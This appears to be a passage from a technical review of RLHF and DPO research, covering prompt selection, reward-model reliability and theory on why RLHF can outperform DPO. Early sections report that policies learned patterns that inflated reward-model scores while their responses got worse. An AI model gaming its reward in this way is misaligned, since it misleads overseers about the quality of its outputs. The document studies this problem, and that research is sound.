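The largest test comes from the technology company ByteDance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with one million training prompts and added five million more, mainly in maths, coding, creative writing and instruction following. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on their test set with or without the additional prompts.

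To find out why, Shen and colleagues looked at the rewards. Programs checked the answers to some reasoning tasks. For other tasks, a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, compared the policy's response with a reference. The reference was a known correct answer where one existed. Otherwise, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model chose as the reference the best of several responses that the policy had generated before reinforcement learning. A score of 0.5 meant that the policy's response was as good as the reference.

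About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that merely inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

The Pre-PPO selection method keeps the new prompts with the lowest reward-model scores. Because typical scores differ between subjects, it normalises the scores within each subject, keeps the bottom 10%, and adds these prompts to the original million. A low score means the policy has room to improve and hasn't yet learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

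On a harder test set, Pre-PPO raised the average score of the larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.1. Logical reasoning improved by 1.8 points and coding by 1.0, but instruction following fell by 0.4. With Pre-PPO, the smaller model kept improving between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps, after the baseline had levelled off. Combined with a schedule that put coding and maths first, Pre-PPO raised the larger model's score in human evaluation from 64.4 to 67.6.

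When Shen and colleagues raised the share of new prompts they kept from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. In another of their experiments, however, putting the rejected maths and logic prompts back in improved performance slightly, so the damage probably came from the creative writing and role-play prompts, for which the reward model had no correct answer to compare responses with.

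The reward model's reliability also affected how long training helped. Scores rose throughout the run on tasks that a program checked, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a correct answer, and until about step 2,100 on tasks where it didn't.

A correct answer or a test program gives the policy new information about each new prompt, which an ordinary reward model can't do. The benefit of Pre-PPO is therefore only partly evidence for preference-free prompts as Li and colleagues analyse them.

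### A case where new prompts helped

In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report a larger benefit. They trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, for one round of DPO on its own responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A published reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt. This training raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 41.3% to 51.6%.

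They then compared ways of running a second round. Reusing prompts from the first round, favouring those with the widest gap between the best and worst scores, gave 55.3% to 56.1%. Using 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts gave 59.8%. The policy wrote fresh responses in both cases and the reward model was the same, so the new prompts seem to have added about four points. Part of this gain may come from the number of prompts, because the reused ones were only a subset of the original 10,000.

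The advantage of new prompts depended on the test and the loss. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, the new prompts gave 55.7% and the reselected prompts about 54.2%, compared with 55.0% before the second round. With three other preference losses instead of DPO, new prompts raised the Arena-Hard win rate by only 2.0 to 2.4 points over the first round.

A language model can also write the new prompts. Ye and colleagues had one write variations on the prompts with the widest reward gaps, and training on these gave 60.1%. Randomly choosing which prompts to vary gave 57.5%, and favouring those with the narrowest gaps gave 52.3%. The method also worked better with better reward models.

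These results are compatible with those of Ivison and colleagues. Ye and colleagues drew their new prompts from the same collection as the old ones, and by the second round the policy had already learned much of what it could from the old prompts. Ivison and colleagues added prompts from other sources during a single round, when UltraFeedback's prompts were still useful.

### Prompts that a reward model could not score

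By 2026, developers could choose among many public prompt collections and several strong open reward models. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a choice at Amazon. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, most of them reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. RLHF came last, partly because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit and using it late limits the model's exposure to it. The reward came from an open 8-billion-parameter model.

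Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets and ran into several problems:

- HelpSteer3 had the more varied tasks, but the reward model couldn't score the policy's responses to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex instructions, or for tasks that require tools, were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't tell whether a response met all the requirements.
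- The unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following.

They settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after they removed examples with empty or otherwise defective responses. The policy trained only on the prompts, without the dataset's responses or preference labels. On Arena-Hard v2, its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

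Before training, the reward model had seemed most reliable on HelpSteer3. On average, it scored that dataset's preferred responses 6.7 higher than the rejected ones, compared with 5.0 for Arena Human Preference, the other candidate, and 4.2 for HH-RLHF. But those scores were for stored responses. A reward model can separate a good stored response from a bad one and still fail to rank two responses from a much stronger policy, which may differ only in whether they follow one of five instructions.

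Chang and colleagues didn't report a run with the same amount of training on the reward model's training prompts, so their gains don't measure the advantage of new prompts. Their failed runs are more informative, because changing the prompts while keeping the reward model fixed was enough to turn RLHF from harmful to useful.

### How to choose prompts

The published selection rules look contradictory. Ye and colleagues favour prompts with a large gap between the best and worst scores. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a filter from Yu and colleagues that does nearly the opposite when training on real users' conversations. The filter drops pairs with a score gap above 1, because a large gap often means that the prompt was unclear and the responses were based on different readings of it. It also drops pairs whose rejected response is short or has a very low score, whereas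 Pre-PPO selects for low scores.

A short calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how the rules can fit together. Take one prompt and move the policy slightly from the reference policy towards the optimum for the reward model $\hat r$, which corresponds to a large $\beta$. The expected true reward $r$ on that prompt changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(\hat r(x,y),\, r(x,y)\big) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho\,\sigma_{\hat r}\,\sigma_r .$$

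Here $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the score and of the true reward across the policy's responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In the earlier two-response example with $\beta = 1$, both standard deviations are 0.5. The formula gives a gain of 0.25 when the reward model is right and a loss of 0.25 when it is exactly wrong. Both are close to the true figure of 0.23.

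A wide gap in scores means a large $\sigma_{\hat r}$, which makes the change bigger, while $\rho$ determines its direction. Favouring wide gaps is sensible for a curated collection like UltraFeedback, where the reward model is probably right about most prompts. In raw conversations, a wide gap may reflect an ambiguous request, so the same rule could select prompts on which the score is uninformative. Pre-PPO avoids high scores because in ByteDance's data they were a sign that $\rho$ had become low or negative.

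The formula covers only the prompt that the policy trains on. The benefit for a target task also depends on how much of what the policy learns carries over to that task, which is why GSM8K's own training problems were more useful than other maths questions, at least with a strong reward model. A new prompt is most likely to help when it resembles the target task and the reward model can rank the policy's responses to it. The broader mix in Ivison and colleagues' experiments met neither condition well, because much of it had little to do with any given benchmark and some of it was unfamiliar to the reward models.

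Developers can measure resemblance without labels. For example, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a method that groups prompts by meaning and picks those with the highest "cohesion" score, which comes from the reward model. The reward model's accuracy, which the report calls critical, is harder to check because errors can't be detected from the score alone.

Checking the reward model on new prompts takes only a little human judgement. If people compare 400 pairs of the policy's responses to a new set of prompts, the rate at which they agree with the reward model has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. ByteDance's researchers discovered the inflated scores by reading responses after they had trained on six million prompts.

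## 2025: why extra data can help when it contains no new preferences

In many of the 2024 tests, policies improved by training on responses that nobody had judged. When the reward model learns from the same labels that DPO uses, it isn't obvious where the improvement comes from. Swamy and colleagues addressed this question in a March 2025 paper, published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions, but RLHF does better in their experiments, and most of the paper is about why.

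### The data processing inequality

The puzzle comes from a basic result in information theory. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then $C$ can't contain more information about $A$ than $B$ does:

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;B),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the *data processing inequality*. Here $A$ is what people prefer, $B$ is the labelled pairs, and $C$ is anything a developer computes from those pairs, such as a reward model, its scores, or the final policy.

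Swamy and colleagues used 92,900 labelled pairs. Each label is a choice between two responses, so it carries at most one bit, and together the labels carry at most 92,900 bits. The reward model then scored 25 new summaries per prompt, about 2.3 million in total. These scores still contain at most 92,900 bits from the labellers. Everything else in them comes from the starting model, which DPO also uses.

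Sampling doesn't add information about preferences either, because a policy's responses depend only on the prompt, its weights and a random number generator. A robot finds out whether it has dropped something, but a language model writing a summary gets no such feedback. It usually can't delete a word it has written, so the standard argument for letting a learner act for itself, that it learns to recover from its mistakes, doesn't obviously apply.

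New responses do add preference information if somebody judges them. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) analyses a learner that can query the true reward on its current policy's responses. In that setting, the error of any method that samples from a fixed distribution falls at most logarithmically with the number of queries until the budget is very large, while the on-policy learner's error can fall polynomially. Each query adds information about the true reward, which a fixed reward model can't do however many responses it scores.

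The inequality limits how much information the labels supply, but it doesn't say how well a particular training method will use it.

### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward function, the log-probability of the response:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{h} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}),$$

where $y_h$ is the $h$-th token and $y_{<h}$ the tokens before it. This is the implicit reward with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy. Swamy and colleagues call it a *local* reward model, because it adds up a score for each token. An ordinary reward model, which gives the finished response a single score, is *global*. Write $\Pi$ for the set of policies available, $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ for the local reward models they define, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of global reward models.

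Theorem 2.2 assumes that $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$. It also replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from a uniform policy. The proof has two steps. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly both minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, here over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same function, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus. That policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, and

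$$e^{\hat r(x,y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

So reinforcement learning returns the same policy that direct fitting finds. If several functions minimise the loss equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions.

Theorem 2.3 brings back the reference policy and proves that RLHF and DPO give the same result. The two theorems depend on these assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies can express exactly the same reward functions.
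- Both methods use the same labels, and every optimisation finds the exact optimum.
- For Theorem 2.3, the policy class contains the policies that would minimise the loss, with and without the reference policy, if any policy at all were allowed.

Theorem 2.3 also requires the reference policy to give every response some probability. This condition fails in Xu and colleagues' counterexample, where DPO moved 90% of the probability to a response that the reference policy never produces.

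The theorems hold even with few labels and poor coverage. They also hold for any choice of reinforcement learning prompts, because the directly fitted policy is already optimal for the learned reward on every prompt, labelled or not. Under these assumptions, neither policy-generated responses nor preference-free prompts could improve on DPO.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for imitation learning. The SPIN method treats each example answer as the preferred response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the policy's own answers have no effect on the average update, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary imitation of the examples.

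### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues then reproduced the conditions of the theorems as closely as they could, using Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. They trained each model to imitate human summaries. From that checkpoint, they trained one copy with DPO and turned another into a global reward model by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score. They used the same labels for both.

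For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. The loss and training settings were the same as for offline DPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones, and the researchers averaged the results over three training seeds.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
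|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. It also added 9.6 and 4.5 points to policies that had already trained on the labels with DPO. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so a gap of six points is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

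The policy generated all the "online" responses in one batch before training, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline, so regularly refreshed responses can't explain the gap. But the online pairs also differed from the labelled ones in more than who wrote them. Each pair was the two extremes of 25 summaries, and one reward model labelled all the pairs, which made the labels more consistent than human labels.

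Optimising too hard for GPT-4o's judgements can't be the whole explanation either. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also measured, without an outside judge, how well the policies fitted the preference data, minus the KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved this measure too.

The theorems assume exact optimisation, so unfinished training is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the methods. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation was equally imperfect for both. But two runs with the same settings can stop at different distances from their optima, and in the linear bandit task unfinished training was the most likely cause of a 20% gap between methods that share an optimum. Offline DPO also gained 2.5 points from a second pass, so one pass had not been enough.

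### Explanations they tested

Tang and colleagues had concluded that a policy learns more from responses it is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism. The labels on those responses come from a reward model fitted to the old data, and with enough computation one could find the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy. Policy-generated responses are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they may still help an optimiser with a limited number of steps. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the order of the same labelled pairs removed most of the benefit.

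Song and colleagues argued that offline methods do worse because they fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but give several reasons why it can't explain the whole gap. Adding a KL penalty to DPO closed only part of it. SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy is of little use. Finally, their own offline and online runs used the same regulariser. This last reason is less convincing, because DPO computes its log ratios only on the responses in its training pairs. The regulariser therefore restrains the policy on other people's summaries in the offline run and on summaries like its own in the online run.

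The gain from online DPO does not seem to come mainly from reward models making better use of varied data than policies do. The human labels covered summaries from many models. To remove this variety, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the imitation model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. With this dataset, offline DPO on the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points is only a little smaller than the 9.6 points in the main experiment. If variety were the main cause, the gain should have shrunk much more.

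In the same experiment, online DPO that started from the imitation model reached 58.8%, only 2.0 points above offline DPO, compared with 6.4 points in the main experiment. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the online method here does little more than relabel the same model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But the offline policy still learned directly from labels, while the online policy still learned through a reward model. If that difference were what mattered, the gap should have stayed about the same. Instead it shrank to a size that could be noise, which suggests that much of the original 6.4-point gap depended on which model wrote the summaries the policy trained on.

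### Adding more than 100,000 prompts

Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues doubt this, because their two methods minimised the same loss on the same number of pairs. They then considered a subtler version of the explanation, in which policy-generated responses might help as redundant data that saves computation, just as filling in extra cells of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. If so, adding more of these responses should help further.

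To test this, they added the prompts from the imitation dataset to those from the preference dataset. The policy wrote summaries for the new prompts too, and the same reward model ranked them. They describe this as nearly tripling the data, but the sizes they list (92,900 preference pairs and 117,000 imitation examples) work out to about 2.3 times as much. The average win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

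This is one of the most direct tests of preference-free prompts on a language model, with the labels, reward model and loss held fixed. Adding the prompts produced almost no gain, even though one pass over the larger set also meant more training steps. Each win rate had a standard error of about two points, so the test could have missed a real gain of two or three points, but not a ten-point gain.

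In Li and colleagues' neural bandit task, by contrast, replacing 50 labelled prompts with 100 new ones cut the optimality gap by 39%. The two results don't conflict, because the prompt error scales as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Going from 50 prompts to 100 lowers that factor from 0.141 to 0.100, a drop of 0.041. At 92,900 prompts the prompt error was already small, so going to about 210,000 lowers the factor only from 0.0033 to 0.0022, a drop of 0.0011, which is 38 times smaller.

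Scaling is only part of the comparison. Most of the bandit gain seemed to come from using new prompts, probably because the reward model had memorised its 50 labels. The Pythia reward models made a single pass over 92,900 labels, which gave them much less opportunity to memorise. Their scores were probably about as good on labelled prompts as on new ones, so there was little to gain from switching to new prompts.

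The extra Reddit posts were also not entirely new. Both datasets come from the same collection, and the policy had already learned from a human summary of every post in the imitation set before preference training began.

All this makes the test weak evidence about the redundancy explanation too. When most of a Sudoku is filled in, a few more cells help little, even if the earlier ones were useful. A stronger test would keep a few thousand labels fixed and vary the number of unlabelled prompts from a few thousand to 100,000. If new prompts matter for language models as they did in the bandits, the benefit should be largest in that setting.

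### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *generation-verification gap*, which means that for many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. A Sudoku solution, for example, takes a minute to check but much longer to find. They treat the reward model as the verifier and the policy as the generator.

They illustrate the difference with a maze. To judge routes through it, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall. A policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell, and it needs training data that determine the correct turn in each one.

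Text has a similar structure. A global reward model reads the finished response. A policy has to choose the next token, and with the entropy bonus the best choice depends on everything that could follow. The score it needs for a partial response $y_{\le h}$ is

$$Q(x, y_{\le h}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{\le h}} e^{r(x,y')},$$

a sum over every possible way of finishing. Even if $r$ is a simple rule, $Q$ may be complicated. DPO fits the policy's token probabilities to the labels, so in effect it has to learn $Q$ directly. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that every reward function corresponds to a policy and the other way round. Swamy and colleagues point out that the two directions can differ greatly in difficulty. Getting from $r$ to the policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas getting from $Q$ to the policy takes only exponentials and a normalisation.

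This still doesn't explain why a large network should need fewer labels to learn the simpler function. By the usual counting arguments, reward models and policies need the same amount of data if they come from equally large classes. The explanation relies on the observation that large neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to learn them, even when they could represent far more complicated ones. There are several competing theories of why.

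The first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward function that fits the labels, and the second stage finds a policy that is optimal for it. Together they search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

A small example shows how many labels this could save. Suppose there are 20 types of prompt, and a policy can behave in one of two ways on each. That makes $2^{20}$ policies, or about a million. Suppose also that there are only 1,024 simple reward functions, each of which determines the right behaviour on all 20 types. If every label is noise-free and rules out half of the remaining reward functions, ten labels are enough to find the right one. A learner that treats all million policies as equally plausible needs 20 labels, one for each type of prompt. After ten labels it can only guess on the other ten types, whereas RLHF can train the policy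 on them without more labels, because the reward function already determines the right behaviour there.

Both learners have the same ten bits from the labels, so RLHF's advantage doesn't violate the data processing inequality. RLHF does better because it also assumes that the true reward is simple, and in this case it is. If the reward were not simple, the same procedure would train the policy to do the wrong thing on the unlabelled prompts.

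Theorem 3.1 makes the argument precise. For any subset of simple reward functions whose optimal policies are all in the policy class, RLHF restricted to those rewards gives the same result as direct fitting restricted to the corresponding policies. DPO would therefore do as well if developers could impose that restriction, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do so without fitting a reward model first. The theorem doesn't establish that real reward models are simple or that simple ones are right, so experiments have to test both claims.

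### Evidence for the generation-verification gap

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this with best-of-$N$, in which the policy writes $N$ summaries and the reward model picks one. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, much smaller reward models worked almost as well as one the same size as the policy. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models gave no noticeable improvement, though switching to a larger policy did help.

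The result may apply only to short summaries, because a larger reward model did help in Ivison and colleagues' tests on a broader range of tasks. Their 70-billion-parameter reward model picked clearly better answers than a 13-billion-parameter one fitted to the same data.

Swamy and colleagues also compared three kinds of reward model on held-out human choices: a global one, a local one without a reference policy, and the implicit reward of a DPO policy. They report the likelihood each assigned to the labellers' choices, where guessing would give 0.5. In that order, the figures were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 for the 1.4-billion-parameter models, and 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models. The global model did best at both sizes, as one would expect if the local and DPO models have to learn something harder.

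But likelihood measures confidence as well as accuracy. DPO multiplies its log ratios by $\beta = 0.05$, so a DPO model that ranked every pair correctly, with a difference of 2 between the log ratios, would get a likelihood of only $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$. The researchers also trained the other models at a tenth of the global models' learning rate, because they had found that a low rate made better DPO policies. Best-of-N is a fairer comparison because only the ranking counts, and it gave the same order. With larger $N$, global reward models picked the best summaries, then local ones, then DPO's implicit rewards.

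Even the weakest of the three, in which a DPO policy wrote several summaries and selected among them using its own implicit reward, raised the win rate. This partly answers the question Rafailov and colleagues had left open, whether a DPO policy could usefully label its own responses, although a separate reward model still worked better.

The most distinctive prediction is that online DPO should gain nothing on tasks where writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks, each time adding a round of online DPO to an offline DPO policy.

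In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had almost no sequence of choices to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the labels and the final judgements. Online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries from a model of the same size. In the other experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary that the model doesn't see. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The offline policy scored 0.354 and the online policy 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358.

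Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so labelled pairs cover more of what the policy might write, and Song and colleagues' coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. ROUGE-L depends on a hidden summary that can't be predicted from a new post, so a reward model's scores are a poor guide to the true reward. Training against inaccurate scores shouldn't help under any of these explanations.

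Another test is to vary the amount of labelled data. With enough labels, DPO should learn the right policy directly, and RLHF's advantage should disappear. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data and found a gap of 10 to 12 points at every size. They conclude that DPO would probably need significantly more labels than the training set contains to match RLHF on summarisation. That is possible, but the gap would also stay constant if its cause had nothing to do with the number of labels.

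In Li and colleagues' neural bandit, training on the policy's own responses reduced the gap, and new prompts reduced it further. Swamy and colleagues' account predicts no benefit from policy-generated data in a contextual bandit, because a single softmax turns the reward into the policy or the reverse, and so the two should be equally hard to learn. Something else must have caused the gains, such as the memorisation and unfinished training that seem likely in that experiment. Extra data can therefore help without a generation-verification gap, and language models may benefit from more than one mechanism.

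### Published objections

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the claim that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because a model has to learn to generate good responses before it can recognise them. They prove that a model can recognise good responses without learning to generate them, because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, and the probability itself can stay tiny.

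Suppose the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and $\beta = 0.1$. For the implicit reward to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 0.1, the total probability of a correct answer needs to rise by a factor of at most $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$. Even with this perfect ranking, the model may still produce a correct answer only about three times in a billion attempts.

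Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. On test examples, its implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, and an ordinary reward model built on the same Pythia model was right 98.0% of the time. The model with the implicit reward generated no valid cycles.

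This undermines part of the evidence above. Swamy and colleagues attributed the lower validation and best-of-N results of local and DPO reward models to the difficulty of learning a generator, but Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to generate them. They suggest instead that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in a response. They don't claim to refute the rest of the account, and accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better *policies* than DPO, since a model that recognises valid cycles but can't write one is a poor policy.

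*Humanline* (2025) challenges the idea that online data are needed. Its experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same number of examples online and offline. Modified versions of DPO and two other methods, KTO and GRPO, matched their online counterparts while training on offline data. Most of the improvement came from regularly updating the reference policy to keep pace with the policy in training, and the rest came from limiting how far probabilities could move. The modified methods didn't work with every offline dataset. The best predictor of whether a dataset would work was how likely its responses were under the starting model.

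That challenges the view that fresh samples are essential, but it is less of a problem for Swamy and colleagues, who also reject that view. In these experiments, the reward model ArmoRM labelled the offline data, a version of UltraFeedback, and also scored the online responses. Both sides of the comparison therefore learned from a reward model, so the experiments don't show what happens when a policy has to learn from human labels without one.

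*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* instead interprets the gap as a case where the reward is realisable but the policy is misspecified. RLHF's advantage would then be permanent, whereas on Swamy and colleagues' account it should disappear with enough labels.

Swamy and colleagues also expect online training to have a larger advantage on problems that require longer planning. When Li and Khashabi compared a model's own responses with those of other models, the advantage of the model's own responses did not grow significantly with output length, either in maths and coding or in creative writing and recommendations. The model's own responses were more useful in maths and coding, where answers are often easier to check than to find, but not in the open-ended tasks. This difference between task types fits the generation-verification account. The lack of a significant length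 effect is some evidence against it, though a longer answer doesn't always take more planning.

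## 2025 to 2026: when a reward model generalises better than a directly trained policy

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues treat RLHF's advantage over DPO as potentially permanent, but they also find conditions in which DPO does better. They first assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, then examine what changes when labels are scarce.

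### Four cases with unlimited labels

With unlimited labels, the labels cover every prompt, so neither method has to generalise. The result depends only on whether the reward models can express the true reward and whether the policies can express the best policy. Shi and colleagues grade policies by expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward realisable | Reward model misspecified |
|---|---|---|
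| **Best policy realisable** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy misspecified** | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO may not close the gap | Either can win. If the two classes match exactly, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat both |

Variations on one small example illustrate most of the table. A prompt has three possible responses: a formal reply, a casual reply and an awkward mixture of the two. People like the formal and casual replies equally and dislike the mixture. The policy has one parameter, $x$, and gives the formal, casual and mixed replies logits of $x/2$, $-x/2$ and 0. The mixture's logit is always between the other two, so the policy can make the mixture unlikely only by strongly favouring either the formal or the casual reply. The reference policy has $x = 0$ and gives each response a probability of one third.

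In this version the policy is misspecified but the reward model is not. Let the true rewards be 12 for formal, 12 for casual and 0 for the mixture, with $\beta = 1$ and $x$ between −4 and 4. RLHF learns the rewards and moves $x$ to one end of the range, which cuts the mixture's probability from 33% to 12%. DPO stays at $x = 0$ because people split evenly between formal and casual, and the comparisons of each with the mixture pull $x$ equally hard in opposite directions. The final objective is about 9.9 for RLHF and 8.0 for DPO.

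Online DPO also ends at $x = 0$, even though every new pair is labelled with true preferences and the sampling scheme was designed to bring DPO's objective close to RLHF's. Whenever the policy leans towards formal replies, the even split between formal and casual pulls it back. The linear bandit with different features for the policy and the reward model is another example of the same case.

Suppose the reward model has this restriction and the policy doesn't. The reward model must score the mixture halfway between the other two replies, and the best fit to the labels scores all three equally. RLHF then returns the reference policy, while DPO learns to avoid the mixture. Extra prompts or responses would not help RLHF here, because the scores don't distinguish between the replies.

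If both classes have the restriction, RLHF and DPO tie, but online DPO can do better. Suppose the true rewards are 24 for a formal reply, 12 for a casual one and 0 for the mixture. The restricted policy can't rank both formal and casual above the mixture. When the labelled pairs come from the uniform reference policy, the comparisons of casual with the mixture keep $x$ at about 1.5, which gives the formal reply a probability of 59%. An online policy generates fewer casual replies as it improves, so those comparisons become rare and it reaches $x = 4$, where the formal reply has a probability of 87%. However, the online learner receives true preferences on its new pairs, which a fixed reward model could not supply.

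When both classes are misspecified and one is larger than the other, the examples are more contrived. In one, the only reward function available to RLHF wrongly scores the first of two equally good responses above the second. This error makes the policy favour the first response, and RLHF beats DPO by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, DPO wins, but the margin calculated from the formulas is only about 0.000005. The propositions prove that a gap can exist in either direction, but not how large it is.

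The lucky mistake also shows that a reward model's fit to the labels can be a poor guide to the policy it produces. Shi and colleagues derive a more suitable measure for the case where the policy class contains the optimum for the learned reward $\hat r$. Improving the final policy means reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_{\hat r}}\Big[\big((r(y) - r(y')) - (\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

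where $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the policy that training against $\hat r$ produces, held fixed while taking each gradient step. Errors count in proportion to how often that policy writes the responses concerned. The usual loss weights them by how often the pairs occur in the preference data.

### When the choice of comparisons misleads DPO

DPO's result depends on this weighting too. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If the true reward is among the rewards DPO's policies can express, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, changing which pairs people compare changes the policy, even with unlimited labels.

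Their example has true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with logits $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With $\beta = 1$, that probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85. RLHF with an unrestricted reward model would learn the true rewards from the same labels, because if the number of comparisons is unlimited, even the small share that includes the second response is enough. It would give the second response a probability of about 67%, for an expected reward of 2.42.

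Song and colleagues had blamed DPO's failures on poor coverage, but in this example the reference policy is uniform, so it covers every response. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, with extra variables that let the implicit reward move outside the restricted set. They report that it consistently beats DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weakened, and also when both were, probably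 because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

These results match the table, but the comparison with a weakened reward model gives DPO another advantage because online DPO drew its preferences from the true reward, while RLHF had to rely on the weakened model. A developer with a fixed set of human labels can't draw new preferences from the true reward.

Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies by others in support. One is the sentiment experiment in which DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, but PPO lost in that experiment even with the true reward.

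### Why a policy has more to learn

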